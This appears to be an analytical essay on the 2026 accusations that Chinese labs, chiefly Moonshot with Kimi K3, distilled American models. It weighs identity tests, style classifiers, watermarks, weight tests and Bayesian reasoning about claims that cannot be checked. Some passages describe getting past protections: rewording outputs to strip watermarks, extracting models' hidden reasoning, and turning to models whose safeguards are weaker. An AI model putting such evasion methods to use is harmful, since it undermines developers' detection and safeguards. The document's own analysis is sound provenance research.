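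A wrong name is more informative when a model gives it consistently. Perceptron Mk1 gave a wrong name in 88 percent of its answers but used more than a dozen different ones, so it seems to have had no settled identity. When Kimi K2 and K2.5, Moonshot's earlier models, gave a wrong name, it was Claude 95 to 100 percent of the time. The researcher also had to exclude hosting services that secretly add their own instructions, which can introduce or hide a name. The researcher detected these services by sending only the word "hi" and counting the tokens they processed.

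*Model self-identification could be subliminally transferred* describes an experiment on what produces such a pattern. The researchers collected answers to 1,000 everyday questions from several commercial models, removed every example that mentioned a model or laboratory, and trained open models on the rest. One of these, the Allen Institute for AI's OLMo-3-32B, named Claude in 52.8 percent of its replies to identity questions after training on answers from Claude Sonnet 4, compared with 2.8 percent after training on answers written by people.

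OLMo's web data probably already linked Claude's writing style with Claude's name, so a model that learned the style also produced the name. When the researchers rewrote Sonnet's answers in crude "caveman" English, the effect nearly vanished in two of the three models they tried.

The experiment suggests that a model can still call itself Claude even if its developer replaces "Claude" with the model's own name before training, a precaution that skeptics of the accusations often say a competent distiller would take. But a thousand answers can be enough to cause frequent misnaming, so a high rate is weak evidence of how much Claude contributed to a model's abilities. A model that names itself correctly may still have been distilled, since OLMo picked up little of the identity of GPT-5.5 or Gemini 2.5 Pro from their answers, and developers can train a wrong name away. The researchers ran each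 setup only once, with 22 questions, and called identity questions weak evidence of distillation.

### The stylistic match between DeepSeek-R1 and ChatGPT

In March 2025, Copyleaks, which sells software for detecting AI-written text, reported that 74.2 percent of the texts it tested from DeepSeek's R1 matched the style of OpenAI's models. Its researchers had trained three classifiers to sort text by model family (Claude, Gemini, Llama or OpenAI) and counted a match only when all three agreed. On new texts from those four families, they reported a false-positive rate of 0.04 percent. The classifiers failed to agree on 99.3 percent of the texts from Microsoft's Phi-4, so they didn't simply assign every unfamiliar model to OpenAI.

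The 0.04 percent figure measures how often the classifiers put, say, a Gemini text in the wrong family, not how often they would match a model to OpenAI when its developer had never trained it on OpenAI's answers. To estimate the second rate, Copyleaks would have needed many models with fully known training data, and few exist.

The classifiers also could not answer "DeepSeek", because it wasn't one of the four families. In *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models* (2025), Mingjie Sun and colleagues trained a classifier to choose among ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Grok and DeepSeek, and it identified the right source 97.1 percent of the time. DeepSeek's writing could thus resemble OpenAI's more than Claude's, Gemini's or Llama's and still be easy to tell apart from OpenAI's.

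The Copyleaks result is evidence that R1 somehow learned from text generated by OpenAI's models. DeepSeek later conceded this during the peer review of its *Nature* paper, but said the text came from web pages. The result fits that explanation as well as it fits deliberate distillation.

Other tests compare models' answers instead of their writing style. *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models* (2025), by Ivica Nikolić, Teodora Baluta and Prateek Saxena, describes a test that gives a suspect model and its supposed parent the same prompts and counts how often both choose the same next token. It then checks whether the suspect agrees with the supposed parent significantly more often than with a panel of unrelated models. On more than 600 models, 90 to 95 percent of the test's positive results were correct, and it found 80 to 90 percent of the derived models.

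Those rates would not apply to a dispute about K3. The models in the study were small, and developers had made the derived ones by modifying the parent's weights, which leaves a much stronger resemblance than distillation does. The share of correct accusations also depends on how many suspects are guilty. Suppose a test catches 85 percent of derived models and wrongly flags 7 percent of the others. About 92 percent of its accusations are right if half of the suspects are derived, but only about 57 percent are right if one in ten is.

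### Watermarks and planted answers

In a watermarking method that John Kirchenbauer and colleagues published in 2023, a secret key sorts the vocabulary into "green" and "red" tokens afresh at each step, and the software makes the model slightly more likely to choose a green one. Readers notice nothing, but anyone with the key can count the green tokens. If a text has T tokens, g of them are green, and γ is the share that chance alone would make green, the test computes

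z = (g − γT) / √(Tγ(1 − γ))

A student model trained on watermarked answers picks up some of the watermark's preference for "green" tokens. Suppose that chance would make half the tokens green and a suspect model produces 5,200 green tokens out of 10,000. Its z-score is then 4, which a model not trained on watermarked text would reach about once in 30,000 tests. Tom Sander and colleagues found in 2024 that they could detect training on watermarked text with high confidence even when it made up 5 percent of the training data.

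The formula rules out chance, but not an innocent source. If users post a model's watermarked answers online and a rival's web crawler collects them, the rival's model can acquire the preference without direct access. A deliberate distiller can also remove the watermark. Leyi Pan and colleagues showed in 2025 that this could be done by rewording the answers before training or by correcting for the watermark when the student model generates text. Outsiders also need the key to repeat the test, and the Treasury secretary did not provide one when he spoke of watermarks in Chinese models.

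A developer can connect particular accounts to a particular model by planting an answer. It sends suspected accounts something it sends nobody else, such as a harmless invented fact or an odd but working way to write a piece of code, then checks whether a rival's model reproduces it. Genius, a lyrics website, used a similar trap before it sued Google. It alternated straight and curly apostrophes in its lyrics so that the apostrophes spelled "red handed" in Morse code, and found the same pattern in Google's search results.

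The developer would have to repeat the planted material many times in its language model's answers, since one odd answer among millions would probably leave no trace in the rival's model. It would also need to give an outside party a dated record of the material before the rival released its model. Otherwise a skeptic could reasonably suspect that the developer had searched the rival's answers for an oddity and then claimed to have planted it. With those precautions, a match would be good evidence of both access and use. The accusations that American companies and agencies made public in 2026 are not known to include such a match.

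### Comparing weights, and the Pangu dispute

A tester who has both models' weights can reach much firmer conclusions. Training starts from random weights, so two models trained separately end up with different weights even if they learn from the same data. In *Independence Tests for Language Models* (2025), Sally Zhu and colleagues at Stanford turned this into a test with a known error rate.

The test relies on the fact that the units inside a layer have no natural order. An engineer can shuffle them and rearrange their connections to match, and the model will give the same answers as before. If two models started from separate random numbers, the order of units in one reveals nothing about the order in the other. The tester measures how similar the original models are, unit by unit, and then repeats the measurement with T shuffled copies of one of them. The p-value, the probability of so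 strong a match between unrelated models, is

p = (1 + the number of shuffled copies that match at least as well) / (T + 1)

With 99 shuffled copies, the lowest possible p-value is 1 percent. A tester who accuses only at that level will wrongly accuse at most 1 percent of unrelated pairs. Zhu and colleagues applied their tests to all 210 pairs among 21 open-weight models and correctly identified every related pair. Because a thief could hide the match by shuffling the units, they also designed a version that still works after such shuffling.

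This kind of test is useful for detecting weight theft or the unacknowledged reuse of an open-weight model. It cannot detect distillation, because the student model starts from its own random weights. Outsiders also can't apply it to Claude or ChatGPT, whose weights are secret.

HonestAGI used a cruder comparison in July 2025 when it claimed that Huawei's Pangu Pro derived from Alibaba's Qwen2.5-14B. For each layer of both models, the group measured the spread of the weights in the attention mechanism (the part that relates each token to earlier ones). The two models' layer-by-layer profiles had a correlation of 0.927, where 1 would mean identical shapes. HonestAGI concluded that Huawei had enlarged the Qwen model and continued training it. Huawei denied this.

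How much a correlation of 0.927 proves depends on how high unrelated models score. A critic who applied the method to Baichuan2-13B, from another Chinese developer, reported correlations of 0.84 to 0.87 with Pangu and Qwen models, despite no known link between them. Models with similar designs and training recipes may develop similar profiles. HonestAGI's figure was higher than the critic's, but without results from many unrelated pairs, nobody could say how often the method would lead to a false accusation.

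An anonymous author who claimed to work on Pangu then alleged that Huawei had built a different, larger Pangu model from Qwen. This was testimony about another model, so it could not make up for the weaknesses in the statistical argument. Alibaba had released Qwen2.5-14B under a license that lets others modify it, so if Huawei did use it, the main questions would be whether Huawei gave the required notices and told the truth about training its own model.

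### What the tests found in Kimi K3

Moonshot's K3 is the hardest case, because many people tested it and the White House had accused Moonshot of distilling a specific model, Anthropic's Fable. Soon after K3's release on July 16, 2026, a screenshot circulated of an answer that identified the model as Claude. The Insider reported that Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at Redwood Research, then published a statistical analysis that found that a significant share of K3's answers did the same.

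Greenblatt's count was reportedly 7 of 48, or about 15 percent. *Does distilling Claude carry the persona with it*, a separate study of seven models, gives his comparison figures and its own results for K3. An earlier survey, *Some models don't identify with their official name*, covers K2.5.

| Model | Test | Answers claiming to be Claude |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.5 | Survey of 102 models, before Fable's release | 39 percent |
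| Kimi K3 | Greenblatt, July 2026 | 7 of 48 |
| Qwen and GPT models | Greenblatt's comparisons | 0 of 48 each |
| Kimi K3 | *Does distilling Claude carry the persona with it*, July 17 | 4 of 10 |
| Kimi K3 | The same study, July 20 | 0 of 40 |

If K3 and Qwen were equally likely to claim to be Claude, a split as uneven as 7 to 0 would arise by chance only about once in 80 comparisons. But that calculation treats the 48 answers as independent, and Greenblatt found that most of the Claude claims came from a single phrasing of the question. K3's true rate in ordinary use could easily be much lower than 15 percent. The drop to zero by July 20 suggests that Moonshot changed something on its servers, and anyone who first ran the test that day would have seen no Claude claims.

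Greenblatt also wrote the opening words of K3's reply and let the model continue, a technique called prefilling. K3 then produced dated identifiers such as "claude-opus-4-5-20251101", which programmers use to request a particular Claude version. Claude models don't give these identifiers when asked about themselves, so K3 probably didn't learn them from ordinary Claude conversations. Some commentators concluded that Moonshot had trained on logs of requests to Claude, where each answer appears next to the identifier.

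Logs are a plausible source, but K3 could also have learned the identifiers from public web pages. Anthropic lists them in its public documentation, and programmers copy them into code that they post online. According to thezvi, K3's training data reportedly runs to early 2026, months after the Opus 4.5 identifier became public. But public code also contains many OpenAI identifiers, and K3 reportedly did not produce those in the same way. This makes web pages a less complete explanation but does not rule them out.

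The web explanation has similar difficulty accounting for the name Claude. ChatGPT has appeared on far more web pages, so a model that learned the wrong name from web text alone should call itself ChatGPT more often. But developers know about that error and train against it. Greenblatt found that when K3's hidden reasoning mentioned a company it should avoid claiming as its creator, that company was OpenAI three times as often as Anthropic. If Moonshot had suppressed "ChatGPT" more thoroughly than "Claude", the remaining mistakes would mostly name Claude.

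The evidence from style is mixed. In scenarios that tempted models to lie, Claude Sonnet 4.6 used phrases like "I want to be direct with you" in 88 percent of its answers, K3 in 11 percent, and GPT-5.2 in none. K3 used em dashes in 95 percent of its answers, close to GPT-5.2's 92 percent, while Sonnet used none. Greenblatt thought that K3 expressed its values in Claude-like language but that its hidden reasoning read more like OpenAI's. But thezvi quotes users who saw Claude's habits in K3's reasoning. The researchers picked their phrases by hand and compared K3 with Sonnet rather than Fable, so their figures don't rule out training on Fable.

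In August, security researchers who had found a way to recover the hidden reasoning of commercial models tested K3's reasoning more directly. They gave K3 the first 1 percent of Claude Opus 4.8's reasoning on a problem and let it continue. K3's answers reportedly became much more like Opus 4.8's. A Qwen model's answers barely moved toward Opus 4.8's in the same experiment, which makes it less likely that K3 was only following hints about the method in the opening. The result points to Opus 4.8, which is less capable than the model the White House named.

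### Was there time to distill Fable?

Anthropic launched Fable 5 on June 9, but the US government's order kept it restricted from June 12 until around July 1, about two weeks before K3's release. Braden Hancock, a researcher at the Laude Institute and co-founder of the data company Snorkel AI, argued that nobody could generate enough data, train a model on it and release the result in two weeks, Dir.bg's *Разследване* reports. Randy Xian, a Moonshot employee, made the same point jokingly on X, writing that the company had apparently trained a new frontier model "in JUST 15 DAYS", Shen reported.

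A model with 2.8 trillion weights takes far longer than two weeks to train from scratch. By a rough calculation, training a nearly finished model on Fable's answers would have been much quicker.

Collecting the data would not have taken long. At DeepSeek's July rate of about 860,000 exchanges a day, a company could match the 800,000 examples that DeepSeek used to fine-tune R1 in under a day, so even the three days in June could have been enough. Training on them is also quick. The number of arithmetic operations is roughly

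6 × (weights the model uses for each token) × (training tokens)

K3 uses only part of its network at a time, about 50 billion weights by thezvi's estimate. Epoch AI estimated that DeepSeek's examples totaled 6.4 billion tokens. Training K3 on that many tokens would take about 2 × 10²¹ operations. A thousand advanced chips, each sustaining 400 trillion operations a second, would finish in about 80 minutes. Real training might be ten times less efficient, but it would still take less than a day. Moonshot would also have needed time to filter the data and test the model, but it had a month between Fable's launch and K3's.

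Nathan Lambert of the Allen Institute for AI objected on different grounds. He argued that imitating a teacher's answers matters less than it used to, because the best models now depend on reinforcement learning, which requires a great deal of computing power. This is a good reason to doubt that copied answers explain most of K3's ability. But a rival can also use Claude during reinforcement learning to grade its own model's attempts. The researcher Gavin Leech, whom thezvi quotes, guessed that Claude accounted for 15 percent of K3's unusually large benchmark gains, with 3 points coming from imitation and 12 from using frontier models as judges. Using Claude as a judge would leave little trace in K3's style.

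Training on the outputs of earlier Claude models can explain every trace described above. K2.5 called itself Claude before Fable existed, the identifier that Greenblatt's study made known belongs to Opus 4.5, and Anthropic had already attributed 3.4 million exchanges to Moonshot in February. The version a model names doesn't establish which one it was trained on, because the models in the OLMo experiment usually named older, better-known versions than the ones whose outputs they were trained on. K3 might therefore name Opus 4.5 even if it had been trained on Fable's outputs.

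Moonshot promised to publish K3's weights by July 27, according to *Kimi K3, and what we can still learn from the pelican benchmark* (Willison, 2026), which appeared on the day of the announcement. The Insider suggested that the weights might clarify the model's origin. They were available by August 10, when *Kimi K3 Safety Audit* (Agarwal, 2026) reported tests on a copy that ran on another company's servers without Moonshot's filter. The audit examined safety, not provenance, but researchers can use the same setup to repeat the identity questions without whatever Moonshot changed on its own service. They can also prefill K3's answers freely and measure the probability K3 assigns to passages from different Claude versions.

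Researchers can use K3's weights to check whether it derives from another open-weight model, but not to prove that Moonshot distilled Fable, because the weights do not include the training data and Anthropic has not published Claude's weights for comparison. Judging by the public tests, K3's training data probably contained a good deal of Claude's text, and it is plausible that Moonshot put it there on purpose. The tests provide almost no support for the claim about Fable, which rests on information that the White House has not released.

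### What Chinese papers and patents describe

Developers sometimes disclose what they trained on. The Straits Times' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals as chip curbs bite* describes a Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese academic papers, patents, company disclosures, job advertisements and government documents. Reuters concluded in November 2026 that distillation from American models had spread from university experiments into ordinary industrial use. Companies had developed software to automate it and hired specialists to prepare the material.

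In a November 2024 paper, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University gave their full method for training a model on answers from OpenAI's o1. They selected about 5,000 answers, translated them with GPT-4o mini and assembled 10,750 examples in two languages, which they used to further train Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B. In February 2026, researchers from the same university and the delivery company Meituan described using GPT-4o to write plans for teams of AI agents, then using those plans to help train a smaller model to coordinate such teams.

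The most awkward document for an accused company is an Alibaba paper of April 2025. It describes using GPT-4 and GPT-4o to generate training material in languages other than Chinese, scoring and refining the responses, and training smaller Qwen models on them. Alibaba later denied that it trains on proprietary models' outputs. The paper contradicts that denial if the denial covers all of Alibaba's past research, but it might refer only to present practice or to commercial products.

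These documents are strong evidence of use because the researchers described their own work and had no obvious reason to invent it. They are weak evidence about the disputed frontier models because the published cases involve small or older student models, OpenAI teachers, and thousands of examples rather than millions of exchanges. None of these cases shows that DeepSeek trained R1 on ChatGPT, that Moonshot trained K3 on Fable, or that anyone used fraudulent accounts.

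The 300 documents Reuters selected also can't show how common distillation is among Chinese AI developers, because a reporter looking for distillation will collect documents that mention it. Companies that distill secretly will be missing. Government documents in the review encouraged distillation to make AI cheaper for manufacturers but did not instruct anyone to distill American models, which is some evidence against a state program.

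People with inside knowledge disagreed about how much distillation contributed. A US official told Reuters that Washington considered it the main reason Chinese models had narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers' operations called it one factor, along with engineering, algorithms and data. All three spoke anonymously and may have favored the answer that suited their side.

### Would slower Chinese releases settle the question?

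If distillation drives Chinese progress, blocking it should slow Chinese developers. OpenAI and Anthropic strengthened their safeguards during 2026, and by late November there were signs of delay. *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026), a Reuters report in The Business Times, stated that Z.AI had not released its next flagship, GLM-5.5, in November as planned. One of Reuters' sources attributed this partly to increasingly effective safeguards against distillation.

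However, access to chips tightened at the same time. On November 19, a US rule took effect that requires licenses for large amounts of advanced computing power that Chinese companies use in overseas data centers. According to the same source, the rule could delay GLM-5.5 until 2027. The rule can hardly explain why Z.AI had not finished training when it took effect, but older chip restrictions might. GLM-5.5 is also about four times as large as the model behind Z.AI's latest release, and projects that size often run late for ordinary reasons.

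Moonshot's position is even less informative about distillation. People familiar with the company said that the interval between its major releases could grow from six months to a year or more if it lost its overseas computing power. If Moonshot slows down in 2027, accusers may credit the distillation safeguards, but these sources had already said that losing computing power could cause such a delay.

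A comparison between companies could help to separate the two causes. Suppose that laboratories that lost both Claude's answers and overseas chips went from a release every 6 months to one every 11, while similar laboratories that had never distilled and lost only the chips went from 6 to 9. The extra delay from losing Claude's answers would be

(11 − 6) − (9 − 6) = 2 months

The second group would be hard to find in practice, because the US agencies have accused six of China's leading developers and outsiders can't confirm that any of the others never distilled. Caution could also slow a laboratory independently of both measures. Reuters reported that Chinese developers had asked their regulator where ordinary use of foreign models ends and organized collection begins.

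Comparing particular skills would be more practical. The safeguards mostly protect reasoning and long programming tasks, while a shortage of chips should hold back a model's general knowledge as well. If Chinese models released in 2027 stall on reasoning and long programming tasks but keep improving in general knowledge, distillation will look more important. Even then, the result would show only how much the laboratories suffered from losing a source of data suddenly, before they had time to build or buy a replacement.

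## How far to discount a claim that cannot be checked

The public cannot inspect the information behind the White House's claim that Moonshot trained Kimi K3 on answers from Anthropic's Fable. Readers can still ask how often a speaker in that position would make such a claim if it were true, and how often if it were false. Under Bayes' rule, the ratio of those two frequencies determines how far to change one's mind.

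### The likelihood ratio

The rule works with odds, which compare the chance that a claim is true with the chance that it is false. A probability of 40 percent means odds of 40 to 60, or 0.67. When somebody makes the claim,

odds afterward = odds beforehand × likelihood ratio

where the likelihood ratio is

P(speaker makes the claim if it is true) / P(speaker makes the claim if it is false)

Dividing the new odds by one plus the new odds gives a probability again.

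Suppose, for illustration, that a reader thinks there is a 40 percent chance that a laboratory distilled a rival's model. A cautious developer would accuse the laboratory in 60 percent of cases where the suspicion was true and 10 percent where it was false. Its accusation multiplies the odds by 6, from 0.67 to 4, which raises the reader's belief to 80 percent. An eager developer would accuse in 70 percent of true cases and 35 percent of false ones, so its accusation only doubles the odds and raises the reader's belief to 57 percent. The eager developer catches more real distillers, but its accusation is weaker evidence because it accuses innocent laboratories much more often.

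False accusations include honest mistakes. If lies account for 2 of the cautious developer's 10 percent and misread logs for the other 8, a reader who is certain that the developer never lies should raise the ratio only from 6 to 7.5, and belief from 80 to 83 percent. A company's honesty therefore does little to show that it identified the right customer.

A motive to accuse matters only if it changes the ratio. Suppose the hope of tighter chip controls leads the cautious developer to make an accusation in 90 percent of true cases and 15 percent of false ones. It accuses more often, but the ratio is still 6. If the same hope raised the figures to 90 and 45 percent, the ratio would fall to 2. A critic who points to a motive still has to explain why it would increase false accusations by a larger factor than true ones.

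The starting probability should come from evidence other than the accusation. Khaleej Times' *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), which carries the Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese documents, quotes a former Alibaba engineer on why distillation appeals to companies short of computing power. A team can pay once for an American model's answer to a difficult question, keep the useful example and train a local system on it. This is a reason to start with a fairly high probability that a Chinese developer has distilled something, but it is much weaker evidence that a particular developer used a particular model. A reader who starts with a high probability because US agencies have accused six companies has already used that accusation and cannot count it again.

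### When silence is evidence

A speaker's silence has a likelihood ratio too:

[1 − P(speaks if true)] / [1 − P(speaks if false)]

For the cautious developer, this ratio is 0.4 / 0.9, or 0.44. If the developer has examined its logs and says nothing, the reader's belief should fall from 40 to about 23 percent.

Victims of weight theft have much stronger reasons to keep quiet, according to the economic models of disclosure. Suppose a company would announce a theft in 5 percent of cases where one had happened and, by mistake, in 1 percent of cases where none had. Its silence would be 0.96 times as likely after a theft as without one, which would lower a 40 percent belief in the theft only to about 39 percent. An announcement would be five times as likely after a theft, and would raise the same belief to 77 percent.

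The probabilities of theft after an announcement and after silence must average to the original 40 percent, weighted by how often each occurs. The cautious developer speaks in 30 percent of all cases, which raises the probability to 80 percent, and stays silent in the other 70 percent, which lowers it to 23 percent. So a reader who would take an announcement as evidence of theft cannot also take silence as evidence of theft.

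Silence can be evidence of a theft when a developer usually issues denials. Suppose a developer answers the same question about its weights every quarter, and issues a clear denial 90 percent of the time when nothing has happened but only 40 percent of the time when it has found a theft. A missing denial is then six times as likely when it has found a theft (60 percent) as when nothing has happened (10 percent), so a reader who had put the chance of theft at 5 percent should raise it to 24 percent. Few developers regularly make such statements, so this inference is seldom available.

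Denials by the accused usually have likelihood ratios close to 1. VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026) reports that Moonshot told Chinese media that changes to K3's architecture, not distillation, had produced its improvements. If 90 percent of innocent companies and 80 percent of guilty ones would issue such a denial, it should lower a 40 percent belief in Moonshot's guilt to 37 percent. Moonshot's denial also concerns the source of K3's gains, so the company could have trained on some of Claude's answers and still be right that the architecture mattered more.

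### Statements that share a source

Suppose a developer accuses a laboratory, a White House official repeats the charge, and an intelligence agency includes it in an advisory. If each statement had a likelihood ratio of 6 and the three were independent, a reader could multiply the ratios to get 216, and belief in the charge would rise from 40 percent to over 99 percent. If all three relied on the developer's logs, there is only one piece of evidence, and belief should rise only to 80 percent.

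An official's repetition of a developer's claim can still add a little evidence, because an official may decline to repeat a charge that looks weak. How much it adds depends on how much more likely the official is to repeat the claim if it is true than if it is false, given that the developer has already made it. If the official would repeat a true claim 90 percent of the time and a false one 75 percent of the time, the ratio is 1.2, and belief in the claim rises from 80 to 83 percent.

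Companies share information to defend themselves, which makes this kind of dependence common. In February, Anthropic wrote that it was sharing technical indicators with other laboratories, cloud providers and the authorities, and that industry partners had corroborated some of its attributions. A partner that had identified Moonshot from its own records before hearing from Anthropic would provide independent confirmation. One that searched for accounts matching Anthropic's indicators might confirm that the same operators were active on its service, but it would repeat any mistake Anthropic had made about who they were. Anthropic did not say whether its partners made their identifications before or after hearing from it.

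OpenAI's September claim about people linked to Moonshot is more independent because it concerned requests to OpenAI's own models. It adds to the evidence that people linked to Moonshot tried to extract American models' reasoning, but it is not direct evidence about Fable.

Press coverage creates the same problem on a smaller scale. On November 26, Reuters cited unnamed people who said that safeguards against distillation had slowed Chinese developers. The Business Times repeated their claim, as did cash.ch's German article *US-Embargo wirft China bei KI-Entwicklung offenbar zurück* and, a week later, VOA. VOA also interviewed two analysts. One, Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, expected the safeguards to affect some laboratories soon because distilled answers are most useful in the later stages of training. His explanation makes the Reuters account more plausible, but he was interpreting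 events rather than reporting something he had seen.

In the German version, one insider said that Moonshot was distilling more from Google's and Meta's models because Claude and ChatGPT had become harder to access. If the insider was well placed, this implies that Moonshot had distilled Claude and ChatGPT before. The same article reports that Moonshot has repeatedly rejected the accusations.

### Why biased speakers are vague

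Economists call a statement cheap talk if making it carries no direct penalty for the speaker. Joel Sobel's *Signaling Games* (2007) formally defines it as talk in which the players' preferences do not depend directly on the message. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) shows how much a listener can learn from such talk when the speaker is better informed and has somewhat different aims.

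Wolitzky (2024) explains in *Cheap Talk*, a set of MIT lecture slides, that a speaker and listener who want the same outcome can communicate everything. If their interests are directly opposed, the listener learns nothing useful. The same is true when the listener faces a yes-or-no decision and the speaker wants a "yes" whatever the facts are. An accuser who would demand sanctions whether or not a theft occurred is in that position, unless a false accusation would hurt the accuser.

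Between these extremes, speakers can inform listeners only by being imprecise. Suppose an accuser knows what share of a rival's ability came from distillation, and every share from 0 to 100 percent is equally likely. The listener wants an accurate estimate, while the accuser wants the listener to believe a figure 10 points too high. If the listener trusted exact figures, the accuser would inflate them, so they cannot be credible. But the accuser can honestly choose between two words, such as "minor" and "significant".

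Let c be the share that separates the two words and b the accuser's bias. On hearing "minor", the listener estimates the middle of the lower range, c/2. On hearing "significant", the listener estimates (1 + c)/2. An accuser whose true figure is exactly c must find the two estimates equally good, so the figure it would like the listener to believe, c + b, has to lie midway between them:

c + b = ½ [c/2 + (1 + c)/2], which gives c = ½ − 2b

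With a bias of 10 points, c is 30 percent. "Significant" covers everything from 30 to 100 percent, and the listener's best estimate is 65. A bias of 5 points allows three words. At 25 points or more, c falls to zero and the listener should ignore the accuser.

Anthropic's phrase "in significant part" and the agencies' word "core" fit this pattern, since both describe how much Chinese progress came from distillation without giving a number. Another explanation for the vagueness is that the speakers probably do not know the number. Either way, a reader should allow for the low end of what the words could mean.

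Biased speakers can be more credible when they make comparisons. Wolitzky gives the example of a seller with two goods who wants only to make a sale. The seller has no reason to lie about which is better, and telling the buyer raises the chance of a sale from one-half to two-thirds. Similarly, an accuser who is equally hostile to all Chinese laboratories has little reason to misreport which one ran the larger campaign. In September, Anthropic attributed over 151 million exchanges between May and July to Alibaba and over 23 million to Moonshot. The success of Moonshot's K3 made Moonshot the more tempting target that summer, so Anthropic's ranking does not look like an attempt to embarrass Moonshot.

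Listeners can also learn more by questioning two biased speakers separately. In a model that Wolitzky describes, both speakers tell the truth because the listener will do something that neither wants if their answers conflict. A regulator could ask Anthropic and OpenAI for sealed accounts of the same reseller network and set the complaint aside if the accounts conflicted. This would work less well if the companies had already shared information with each other, as members of the Frontier Model Forum do.

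### What makes an accusation more credible

Few real statements carry no penalty at all for lying. Navin Kartik's *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* treats cheap talk, where there is no such penalty, as one end of a continuum, with models in which people may stay silent but cannot lie at the other. *Cheap talk models* (2025), a Duke University course lecture, suggests that the assumption of truthfulness may suit companies' 8-K reports to the SEC. It is less suitable for managers' earnings forecasts, which have some legal protection. An unsworn blog post about a foreign rival is closer to cheap talk than either.

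A penalty makes an accusation more credible if it threatens liars more than honest accusers. Suppose a false accusation would gain a company $10 million but carry a 20 percent chance of being exposed by an inquiry and leading to a $60 million fine. The expected fine is $12 million, so lying would lose the company money on average. An honest accuser has much less to fear from the same inquiry. If the threat reduced the cautious developer's false accusations from 10 to 4 percent of cases, and its true ones from 60 to 48 percent, the ratio between the two rates would double to 12 and an accusation would raise belief to 89 percent. Lobbying does not have this effect, because it costs the same whether or not the accusation is true.

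Statements against the speaker's interest also deserve more weight. In its September report, Anthropic conceded that some attempts to extract Claude's hidden reasoning had succeeded, which is awkward for a company that sells model access to security-conscious customers. The company also said that Zhipu gave up trying to distill Fable's cybersecurity skills because of Fable's safeguards, a more convenient claim because Anthropic sells Fable. But it added that Zhipu's employees then turned to Claude Opus 4.6 and another company's model because they judged those safeguards weaker, and this unflattering detail about Opus makes the story more believable. An apparent confession can still serve another purpose, since admitting that attackers sometimes succeed also supports Anthropic's case for government help.

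Checkable detail raises the ratio because a false accuser would avoid it. Anthropic's report lists web domains, a network address and app package names for a network of fraudulent dating apps. Its account of MiniMax is harder to check because it does not name the shell company that MiniMax allegedly used to resell access to Anthropic's and OpenAI's models and to harvest customers' exchanges. With the name, reporters could search ownership records. If 30 percent of truthful accusers but only 2 percent of false ones would publish it, an accusation that included the name would have a ratio of 15. Omitting the name is much weaker evidence against the claim than including it would be in favor, since Anthropic might be protecting an investigation.

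Admitting the limits of a claim is a weaker sign of care. Anthropic said that Moonshot and DeepSeek had used Claude's answers to serve customers, but wrote that its investigation did not indicate that Xiaomi had. It also said it did not know whether Moonshot had told customers that it was forwarding their requests. An accuser that only wanted to make the companies look as bad as possible would have left out both remarks. But anyone can add a few qualifications to a false story, so such remarks should raise the ratio only slightly.

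A record of earlier accusations can replace guesswork with a rough measurement. If 80 percent of a speaker's past accusations proved true, and the suspicions had started with a 40 percent chance of being true, the implied ratio is

(80 / 20) / (40 / 60) = 6

An accuser's track record is hard to rely on because outsiders confirm or refute few accusations, and those are probably the easiest to check. A good record of tracing hackers is also little evidence that a company can judge what a rival did with text on the rival's own computers. No court is known to have tested the American developers' 2026 distillation claims against Chinese laboratories, so the developers have almost no record on this subject.

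### The Kimi K3 accusation, step by step

The claim that Moonshot built K3 from Fable's answers is true only if someone obtained those answers, Moonshot was behind it, Moonshot used them to train K3, and they contributed enough to K3 to justify saying it was built from them. A reader can estimate the probability of each condition, assuming the earlier ones are true, and multiply the estimates to get the probability of the whole claim.

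| Claim | Chance if the earlier claims are true | Chance that all claims so far are true |
|---|---|---|
| Access: somebody collected Claude's answers in bulk without permission | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Actor: Moonshot was behind some of this collection | 0.80 | 0.76 |
| Use: Moonshot trained the released K3 on Fable's answers | 0.40 | 0.30 |
| Share: those answers account for much of K3's ability | 0.20 | 0.06 |

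The access figure is high because several companies report such traffic and resellers openly sell access. The figure for Moonshot's involvement is lower because Anthropic has not released the metadata it used to identify the company.

The 0.40 for use combines evidence in both directions. A reader who starts at 40 percent and gives Kratsios's statement a ratio of 2 would reach 57 percent. Anthropic's September report should then lower that estimate. Anthropic wrote that the distillation campaigns it had detected since February targeted its Opus-class models, and that Moonshot had sent Opus the vast majority of the customer requests it relayed. Only one distillation case in the report involved Fable or the related Mythos models, and it appears to be Zhipu's, since Anthropic describes an attempt on Fable by Zhipu but none by Moonshot.

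This omission is informative because Anthropic had the best logs and strong reason to support the White House. If Anthropic would have mentioned Fable in half of the cases where Moonshot had trained on it, and almost never otherwise, the omission has a likelihood ratio of about 0.5, which brings the estimate back to 40 percent. The ratio should not be much lower, because Moonshot could have bought Fable transcripts that Anthropic's logs would not connect to it, and officials could have asked Anthropic to leave the matter out. The September advisory repeats the charge but gets no separate weight here, because it may rest on the same information as Kratsios's statement.

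A weaker version of the claim would be much more likely to be true. If the third step were only that Moonshot trained K3 on answers from some Claude model, the provenance tests and the insider's remark might justify giving that step a probability of 0.90 instead of 0.40, and the combined chance would be 68 percent.

Multiplying the probabilities along one chain of events can also make an accusation look less likely than it is, because the same result may have come about another way. Even if Moonshot collected no answers itself, it could have bought Fable's from a reseller. If we assume a 10 percent chance of that in the remaining 24 percent of cases, it adds about 2 points, for a total of roughly 33 percent.

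### How intelligence analysts express doubt

American intelligence agencies have rules for putting such estimates into words. ODNI's *Analytic Standards* (2015), a directive usually cited as ICD 203, assigns a range of probabilities to each term for likelihood.

| Term | Probability |
|---|---|
| Almost no chance | 1–5 percent |
| Very unlikely | 5–20 percent |
| Unlikely | 20–45 percent |
| Roughly even chance | 45–55 percent |
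| Likely | 55–80 percent |
| Very likely | 80–95 percent |
| Almost certain | 95–99 percent |

On this scale, the Fable claim is "unlikely" at an estimate of 30 percent, while the weaker claim about some Claude model is "likely". If the NSA, CISA and FBI used the scale in writing that distillation took place "likely with Chinese government awareness", they left a 20 to 45 percent chance that the Chinese government did not know. It is uncertain whether they used it, because the directive covers intelligence agencies and exempts purely law enforcement information, and the advisory was a joint document.

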